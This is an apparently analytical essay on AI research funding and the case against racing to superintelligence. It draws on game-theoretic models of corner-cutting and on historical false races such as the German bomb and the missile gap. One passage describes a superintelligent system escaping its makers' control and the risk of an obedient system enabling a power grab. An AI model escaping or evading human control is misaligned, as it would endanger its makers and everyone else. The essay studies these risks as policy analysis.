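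Geoffrey Hinton, who had started a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, was one of those who left. He worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Neural networks were unpopular even within AI, partly because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT had published a book in 1969 that showed how little the simplest ones could do. Hinton struggled to get funding for this work in Britain and moved to California in 1978.

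In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that made backpropagation widely known. This method traces a network's error back through its layers, so that each connection can change in the direction that reduces the error. They thanked the US Office of Naval Research and a private charity, the System Development Foundation, for supporting the work. Hinton, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, also had money from the NSF. But he disliked relying on the military, which paid for much of American AI, and in 1987 he moved to Toronto with help from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit body funded by governments and private donors.

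Enthusiasm for neural networks rose in the late 1980s and faded in the 1990s. Canada's science research council kept funding Hinton. In 2004 the institute set up a programme under him that brought together researchers who still believed in the approach, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Two years later Hinton's group published a way to train networks with many layers, which helped revive the field.

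Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, owes its modern form largely to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton. They met at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, on a project that the US Air Force had commissioned to test a theory by one of its scientists, Harry Klopf. Klopf thought that brain cells might behave like pleasure-seekers, each trying to get more of some kinds of stimulation and less of others. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson showed that a simple learning system could teach itself to balance a pole on a moving cart, again with Air Force money. The NSF later supported Barto's group for many years. In 2003 Sutton moved to the University of Alberta, where the provincial government helped pay for his research.

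Companies also funded some of this research. Sutton spent nine years at the laboratories of GTE, a telephone company, and did some of his most important work there. At AT&T's Bell Laboratories, LeCun developed neural networks that read the handwriting on bank cheques. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a reinforcement learning program that played backgammon almost as well as the best human players.

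These ideas survived because researchers could usually find another funder to ask. Hinton worked in three countries and drew on money from a navy, a charity and two national science agencies. No single source provided the sustained funding Bush wanted, and this history doesn't show that only governments saw the ideas' promise. It is a strong argument for having many funders, but a weaker one for trusting any single agency to know what to fund. The agencies also supported many unpopular ideas that deserved to be unpopular, and few people have written about those ideas.

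### Products do not simply follow from science

Critics have attacked Bush's picture of how research leads to products, which later writers called the linear model. The OECD's manual warns against assuming this fixed sequence from basic research to development. In practice the order often runs the other way. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. In computing, magnetic core memory came from Whirlwind, a project that began as a flight simulator for the Navy and became the basis of an Air Force warning system. Its engineers needed fast, reliable memory and did not wait for a new theory of materials.

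Nelson came to share much of this criticism. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he recalls that studying the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley concluded that the existing theory was wrong or incomplete, and his attempt to repair it contributed to a Nobel Prize. Nelson says he was wrong in 1959 to suppose that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. By 2006 he thought that most modern science, including most university science, belonged to fields with practical aims, such as cancer research and computer science. In surveys, industrial research managers said these fields also helped their companies most.

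Bush's account also differs from what the American government paid for. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, points out that when federal research spending peaked in the late 1960s, the overwhelming majority went to development. Even now, less than 10 percent of the work in the government's own laboratories is basic research.

Few specialists defend the linear model today, and a White House report of July 2026 rejects it outright. But the model is hard to give up. Pirtle (2026), in *A better mythology for science?*, notes that the same report also describes science as the "pool of knowledge" beneath technology, which is nearly Bush's image.

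The criticism weakens one part of Bush's case. If practical problems often prompt the best questions, a government gains little by funding pure research in isolation from people who build things. It also has good reason to fund ambitious systems, as DARPA did. The criticism also weakens any claim that more basic research will automatically bring more products.

This objection weakens the argument about markets much less, because that argument depends on whether a company can collect enough of the benefit, not on whether the knowledge came from a theorist or from an engineer with a broken amplifier. Nelson still thought in 2006 that basic findings should be open to everyone, because technology advances fastest when many people can try competing ideas. His main worry by then was that courts had allowed patents on isolated genes and other research tools, which let their owners keep rivals out.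 He did think the market-failure argument was incomplete, because showing that companies do a job badly doesn't explain why universities do it well. Explaining that requires looking at how scientists share results, train students and judge each other's work.

### Company money, computing power and data

The other objection is more specific to AI. Neural networks were mainly an academic interest for decades, then improved enormously within a few years once companies had faster chips, more data and a reason to spend. The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained their network with backpropagation, which was then at least 26 years old. The equipment and data had changed, and they used two graphics cards made for video games and about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Google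 bought the three men's new company for $44 million within months. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton wrote that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that simpler methods which could use more computing power had repeatedly outperformed those programs. On this view, the many clever ideas that came out of decades of grants mattered less than cheaper chips. If so, a larger research budget in 1990 might have achieved very little, because no grant to a computer science department could have supplied the hardware of 2012.

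I think the last point is right, and supporters of steady funding should accept it. But the long wait for hardware also illustrates why companies would not have paid for the research. Speech recognition had a similar delay. The mathematics of hidden Markov models, a way of inferring spoken words from sound, was developed about twenty years before personal computers were powerful enough to use it. A company that funded such an idea at the start would probably have seen others make the money. When the chips did arrive, most of the people who knew what to do with them had learned it in publicly funded university groups. They might have been replaceable, since several researchers discovered backpropagation independently. But Google paid $44 million for a company with three people and no products, which suggests that such knowledge was scarce.

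The objection is stronger when applied to current policy. The companies that once found AI too distant now see it as their main business. According to Donovan, American businesses fund a third of the country's basic research, up from 19 percent in 2000. He says they favour early-stage work that fits their commercial aims, such as AI and quantum computing. Nelson and Arrow's argument gives a government little reason to fund research when a company expects to earn back the cost of doing it.

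The argument still applies to work that companies cannot easily profit from. Donovan's example is the venom of the Gila monster, a desert lizard, which eventually led to obesity drugs. No company looking for a treatment would have started there. Within AI, the nearest equivalent is research on approaches that compete with the ones companies already sell, as neural networks once did.

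## The case against racing for superintelligence

Opponents of racing do not want governments to hurry towards superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this case without disputing what supporters of a race believe. They argue that if those beliefs are true, the race will probably end badly even for the winner.

### Two assumptions and three dangers

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence needs to hold two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, superintelligence would have to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a rival could still threaten to retaliate. The second belief is that governments are rational,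 understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either belief, but they argue that three dangers follow if both are true.

One danger of a race is war. If China saw that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack data centres and chip factories first, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. This argument assumes that the rival can see the project coming and expects to lose. If the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, it isn't racing, and nobody needs to race against it. It may not notice a secret project, but construction sites, electricity use and chip purchases are hard to hide. If it expects to win, the race must be so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival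 that can't keep up by stealing the work has more reason to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a government would attack. Officials who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them striking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. The three authors think an attack would be more likely once AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also describe more ordinary routes to war. Governments cannot count AI systems as they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe they were stronger, and automated weapons would leave them less time to think in a crisis. The danger of a deliberate attack therefore depends on whether leaders believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, even if they are wrong. People who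 campaign for a race by promising that advantage may make an attack more likely.

Another danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts in ways they did not intend. A system that could defeat the world's armies would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control. It would also be harder to control, because a sudden advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop new safety methods. This assumes that methods that work on weaker systems will not automatically work on much stronger ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a reader who expects control to be easy can accept both of their starting assumptions and still reject this part of the argument.

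The third danger is that a few people gain too much power. This could happen only if the system stayed under control and courts, elections and officials could not restrain whoever gave it orders. An army can already overpower a country's citizens, but a coup needs many soldiers to obey, and some may refuse. An obedient superintelligence would remove that protection unless its designers built in limits that its operators could not override. A race makes it harder to build in such limits, because the work would happen quickly, in secret and without public debate.

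A state would have to survive all three dangers to benefit from winning, so even moderate risks add up. With a hypothetical 80 percent chance of surviving each one, it would have only about a 50 percent chance of surviving them all.

The argument is much weaker against someone who only wants to avoid falling far behind. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence.

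### Is the prize worth it?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A state with the thirtieth generation of some AI system might dominate a rival with the fifteenth, but not one with the twenty-ninth. Large leads are hard to keep, because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. Self-improving AI might open a large gap quickly, but such fast progress would also make it more likely that no government controlled the result, in which case none would have won.

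They also respond to a common argument for speed, that safety researchers need powerful AI systems to study and to help with their work. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. A government could in principle compensate by doubling the amount of safety work done each month, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull people and computing power away from that work. They add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a developer will not stop when a system fails them. Even perfect alignment would not rule out a preventive war or the misuse of an obedient system.

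To show how these points change the incentives, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a score. In the usual argument for racing, two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about the prize. A country whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing.

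If its rival holds back, a country neither gains nor loses by racing, but if the rival races, racing earns it 1 point instead of 0. On these scores, a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores matters, but the order is enough to produce this result. Their case therefore depends on the further claims that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

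Katzke and Futerman use scores that favour restraint more clearly: 10 each if both countries hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for its rival. This is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be better than even. The answer depends on how bad a race would be compared with the value of winning it, and anyone choosing the scores has to assume that.

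### A model of teams that cut corners

Teams that fear a disaster may still take risks that make one likely. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) explains how this could happen.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

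A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is small, teams have similar skills and cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, and because winning is worth about 0.8 to it, it gains about 0.008. But its AI is also slightly more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are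 both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone.

The race then ends in disaster half the time. Both teams would have been better off if both had chosen complete safety, because each would still have won half the time and the winner's AI would always have worked.

The same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en) for any number of teams. In the second case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. In the third, all capabilities are public, and the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, for example, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3, because the second team could not overtake it even by dropping all precautions. The safety level cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases.

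Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, it is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en, and zero otherwise.
- If each team knows only its own, it is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is less than en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
- If everyone knows everything, it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is less than e. Otherwise it is that same expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

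The table applies these formulas to the two-team example and then changes one number at a time.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the hostility (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More hostility always increases the risk. More teams usually increase it too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. For example, when hostility (e) is 1 and the importance of skill (µ) is 10, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

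The risk is lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' as well lowers the risk in the third row of the table and raises it in the fourth.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for a real race. The model also treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy, even if the disaster is human extinction. It assigns capability at random, so it cannot show what a larger research budget would do. Teams in the model choose their safety levels once, and they cannot make agreements, watch each other and respond, or attack each other.

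*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race or pause, where a catastrophe can be much worse than losing the race. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. If it would be less bad and the countries are nearly level, both race. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause are still limited but improving as more people take the danger seriously.

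### If neither side can check the other

The most common reply to the case against racing is that a country that holds back while its rival secretly races will face the dangers of the race and probably lose it too. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this reply succeeds. In their model, the first country to build AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either country rushes, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that doesn't rush while its rival does has a less than even chance, x, of being first.

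Rushing against a cautious rival therefore gains a country an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both rush. If it is less, both can hold back, but each still wants to rush if it expects the other to, because it then bears c whether or not it rushes.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so the gain from rushing is 12. If c is 24, the model implies that a country should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will do the same. If c is 120, the threshold falls to 10 percent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections do not have to be perfect if a race is dangerous enough. But a government that thinks the danger is small would need more confidence that its rival will hold back, and governments may disagree about how large the danger is.

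*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the measure leaves out the harm from a disaster that hits both countries. The paper shows why a government that thinks only about relative power will race, but not that governments have to think that way.

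Inspectors who check that a country is keeping its promises may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and would look different from civilian AI. That is less plausible now than in 2024, because companies build enormous data centres for ordinary customers and inspectors would learn little from the size of a building.

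More openness could still help, especially when there is an agreement to protect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change their speed at any time. If each can see what the other is doing, it can speed up when the other does, and this threat helps keep both slow. If companies can hide new systems for a while, they gain more from cheating and restraint is harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases risk, but in their model each team makes a single choice, so it can use what it knows about its rivals only to decide how much to gamble.

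### If one side is clearly ahead

Some supporters of racing argue that it could make AI safer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. The formula for public capabilities supports this argument up to a point, because a leader with twice the lead can maintain twice the safety level.

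Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan needs several things to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, persuade or force China to accept its safety rules, and avoid handing power to a dictator at home. It would also have to choose to use its lead for safety work, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about alignment.

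Another problem is that a lead gives only limited time for caution, because the follower may keep racing. In one situation that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the follower races on because it sees a chance to overtake. Similarly, when the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain themselves, the follower still races until it catches up. The leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up.

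How the leader gets its lead also matters. If the leader speeds up, its rival may speed up too, and the gap may not grow. Export controls of the kind the USCC now favours could widen the gap without speeding up American work, though they might also increase hostility.

Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks the greatest danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other, so getting through it faster could be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument is reasonable if the main risk is a misunderstanding between governments, but moving faster does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AGI.

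### What governments would pay for instead

Opponents of racing would spend a larger share of AI research funding on making restraint possible, without necessarily spending less overall. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported slowing development so that safety work could catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists then asked the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools.

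Much of this work is about verification, or checking that a country or company is keeping an agreement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes registering every advanced chip under its own number and randomly auditing where the chips are. Auditors could also send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip being used for an undeclared training run would respond too late, and the auditors would learn nothing else about its work. These methods assume that the most capable AI will continue to need vast numbers of scarce chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make ordinary hardware sufficient in the long run, so the checks may only work for a limited time.

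Joint safety research is easier to start because it does not require either side to slow down. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Who's Driving?* (2025) adds that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more parties join.

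Fudenberg and Koh's model also supports spending on safety. The companies in it are more likely to restrain themselves when safety advances faster. But even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can, a race is still possible, since each company may race only because it expects the other to. Safety research can therefore make an agreement easier to reach, but it does not remove the need for one.

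The largest proposals are for shared institutions. Belfield suggests an international AI agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, and an agreement that only countries that follow the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. He also proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together with companies, starting with a pilot project that would gradually absorb competing projects. Others want a single worldwide project, which would revive the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

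Armstrong and colleagues also favour mergers, because having fewer teams usually reduces the risk. But China could see a project limited to allies as a crash programme with more members. In their model, when nobody knows any team's capability and µ is 1, three teams with a hostility of 0.5 face a 33 percent risk of disaster. If they merge into two blocs and hostility rises to 1, the risk rises to 50 percent.

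## Was the rival really racing?

A crash programme is easiest to justify when a rival is close behind. American leaders feared a German atomic bomb in 1942, a huge Soviet missile force in 1957 and a Soviet Moon landing in the 1960s. Germany decided not to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union built only a handful of its first long-range missiles. The Soviet lunar programme did exist, but it started late and was short of money.

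### The German atomic bomb

Allied scientists had good reasons to worry about Germany. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. By the end of April 1939, according to The New York Review of Books, German scientists were telling their army that uranium might make a new kind of explosive. The army had a research programme by August, and in October it took over Berlin's leading physics institute.

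Later fears rested more on guesswork. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work. He assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew, an assumption that also helped his case for speeding up his own project.

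Compton was right about German science, but he misjudged Germany's plans. The historian Mark Walker finds that Germany and the United States had achieved similar results up to the summer of 1942. But the German army had already concluded that the research could not affect the outcome of the war, and had handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb, and Germany dropped the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons: a bomb would have taken three or four years, arms factories needed the workers and materials, and Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. Small-scale research continued, but Germany never built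 the factories a bomb required, having given up at almost the same time as the United States began building its own factories.

The British were the first to realise that Germany's bomb project was making little progress. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Military History Now, 2018), a popular account, describes how the intelligence officer R. V. Jones noticed German journals publishing nuclear research that was one or two years old. He inferred that Germany had kept the work secret while it hoped for a bomb and released it after giving up. British agents could also follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and they saw no sign of large factories. British intelligence had reached its conclusion by the end of 1943, though the Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates it to that summer.

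Groves was not persuaded. In January 1944 he replied that the British evidence was "indirect and negative", and that he could not treat the matter as closed while other explanations remained possible. That November an Allied team searching captured laboratories found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Wellerstein writes that Groves still seems to have had doubts until the following spring.

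The news did not slow the American project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned in late 1944 that they had given up long before, he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. By then the project had other purposes. According to the Nuclear Museum, Rotblat remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In 1943, Vannevar Bush and Roosevelt had discussed the bomb's possible use against Japan. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

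### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The United States expected to have far fewer, and politicians began to talk of a "missile gap".

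*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection by Bird and Bird, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of where the 500 came from. Air Force analysts had earlier predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 long-range bombers, roughly the number they thought an attack on the United States would need. They assumed that a Moscow factory built the bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was building in batches of five, so the forecast was far too high. After Sputnik the agencies dropped the bomber forecast, but the Air Force kept the number and applied it to missiles.

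The forecasts then fell, though the agencies disagreed about how far. The table gives their estimates of how many Soviet ICBMs were ready to launch in 1961, taken from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), Bird and Bird, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
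|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |

The true number was lower still. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, later put it at four missiles on one site, when the United States had about forty. The CIA's own history also describes the September range as somewhat high.

The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had reason to prefer low estimates of Soviet strength. Their estimates were the most accurate, but other analysts discounted them partly because of that motive.

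By August 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs, and it then paused testing, an early clue that it might not be racing. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that this made no sense, because a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. He concluded that the CIA was missing some of the tests. But Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy very few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model.

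The CIA noticed how little evidence it had, but its analysts reasoned that the missiles could still exist. That was reasonable at the time, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting of mass production. To refute him, the analysts had to search nearly everywhere a missile could be. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures than all 24 spy-plane flights over the country. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half the likely missile areas, and they made the largest cut to their estimate of Soviet missiles.

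The American build-up continued anyway. Robert McNamara became defence secretary in January 1961 and recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he discovered within three or four weeks that the gap favoured the United States. Hindsight may have influenced his memory, since Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961. Either way, McNamara knew the truth for most of his time in office, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 missile launchers on submarines. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) defended this kind of planning by arguing that security meant "assuming a worst plausible case".

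The Soviet Union then expanded its own missile force, partly because it feared an American first strike, according to Macmillan's *The Arms Race and the Nuclear Brink*. It would probably have built many of these missiles anyway, since work on the better model had begun by about 1958. Still, the United States had reacted to a race that barely existed and given the Soviet Union a reason to start racing. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that American analysts then made the opposite mistake in the 1960s, when they tended to underestimate Soviet forces because they did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up.

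### The race to the Moon

President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. The Soviet Union was ahead in rockets, and Kennedy's advisers chose the Moon partly because it was far enough away for the United States to catch up. They expected a race, which the Soviet Union eventually joined.

Soviet leaders did not approve a Moon landing programme until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and they did so partly in response to Apollo. They gave the landing to Sergei Korolev's design bureau and a flight around the Moon to a rival bureau under Vladimir Chelomei. Korolev fell out with the country's leading engine designer over fuel, so he turned to a maker of aircraft engines. Its rocket engines were small, and the first stage of his giant N1 rocket needed thirty. The programme had much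 less money than Apollo, and it lost Korolev, who died in January 1966. Its engineers never test-fired the complete first stage on the ground.

All four N1 launches failed, between February 1969 and November 1972. The second destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The Soviet government abandoned the rocket in 1974, and its officials denied until 1989 that they had been racing to the Moon.

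American intelligence had a fairly good picture long before then, because satellites could photograph the enormous launch site. In April 1968 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would not attempt a Moon landing before the second half of 1971, unless everything went perfectly. They thought a flight around the Moon could come much sooner. That was one reason NASA sent Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon in December 1968. Another was that NASA's lunar lander was behind schedule and not ready to fly.

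The Soviet lunar programme shows that a secretive government can deny being in a race while it is competing, so a lack of official statements is weak evidence that a rival isn't racing. But NASA had more time than the public thought, and could probably have landed a year or two later and still been first.

### Why well-informed people believed in a race

Belfield's essay is about people who disliked nuclear weapons and helped build them anyway. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. He then helped persuade the American government to start work on a bomb because he believed he was racing Hitler. Ellsberg wrote a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944. At RAND in the late 1950s, he worked seventy-hour weeks to prevent a Soviet surprise attack, and did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

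Neither man was foolish or badly connected. Belfield thinks access to secrets made Ellsberg's mistake worse, and Kaplan explains how. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its yearly estimates to outside contractors, so RAND's analysts saw only the Air Force's numbers. They tested their conclusions by assuming 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they thought was cautious. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected only 50.

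Secrecy is a weaker explanation for why the build-up continued after the error came to light. Belfield argues that the high classification of the new estimate kept the myth alive. But a newspaper columnist printed the estimate's main conclusion four days after the agencies finished it, and the build-up still went on. By then many people's careers, contracts and votes depended on the build-up.

Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that the missile gap brought large ICBM forces forward by about five years. These are guesses, though it is reasonable to doubt that Congress would have paid for the Manhattan Project in peacetime. He goes too far when he writes that Germany had no serious nuclear programme during the war. Walker's history suggests that Germany and the United States had made similar progress until mid-1942, and that neither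 could have known which would continue.

That uncertainty is the best defence of Szilard, and it supports the same insurance argument that Kuiken, of the US-China commission, made about AI. If losing a race would be a hundred times as bad as paying for an unnecessary programme, and the programme would certainly prevent the loss, it would be worth starting if the chance that the rival was racing were more than 1 percent. Belfield accepts that the atomic scientists were "arguably right, ex ante".

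The calculation changes if the programme might provoke the rival. Suppose an unnecessary programme also had a 5 percent chance of starting a race that ended as badly as losing one. To justify the programme, the chance that the rival was already racing would then have to be nearly 6 percent. The risk of provocation hardly mattered in 1942, because the United States was already at war with Germany, but it mattered much more in 1957, when the Soviet Union was still deciding how many missiles to build.

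The defence also weakens as evidence comes in. Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, and Compton's was understandable in 1942, but by late 1944 the threat could no longer justify the project. A government that starts a programme as insurance needs to decide in advance what would make it stop.

Belfield chose his two cases as warnings, so they do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. He also mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American forecast that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, when it took four. The Soviet Union overestimated a rival too. It secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the Americans were cheating on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. President Nixon had in fact ended the American programme in 1969. In the 1980s American officials were also alarmed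 by Japan's Fifth Generation computing project, which ended with few buyers.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were some months behind the best American ones. China also made the best models that anyone can download and run. It was therefore a much closer competitor than Germany was in 1944 or the Soviet Union was in missiles in 1961. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading American companies had stronger unreleased ones.

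A small gap does not show that the Chinese state is running a crash programme, because Chinese companies can stay close to the leaders by competing with one another, learning from published research and copying what works. Some Chinese companies do want AGI. The founder of DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American observers in January 2025, has called AGI the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has said much the same.

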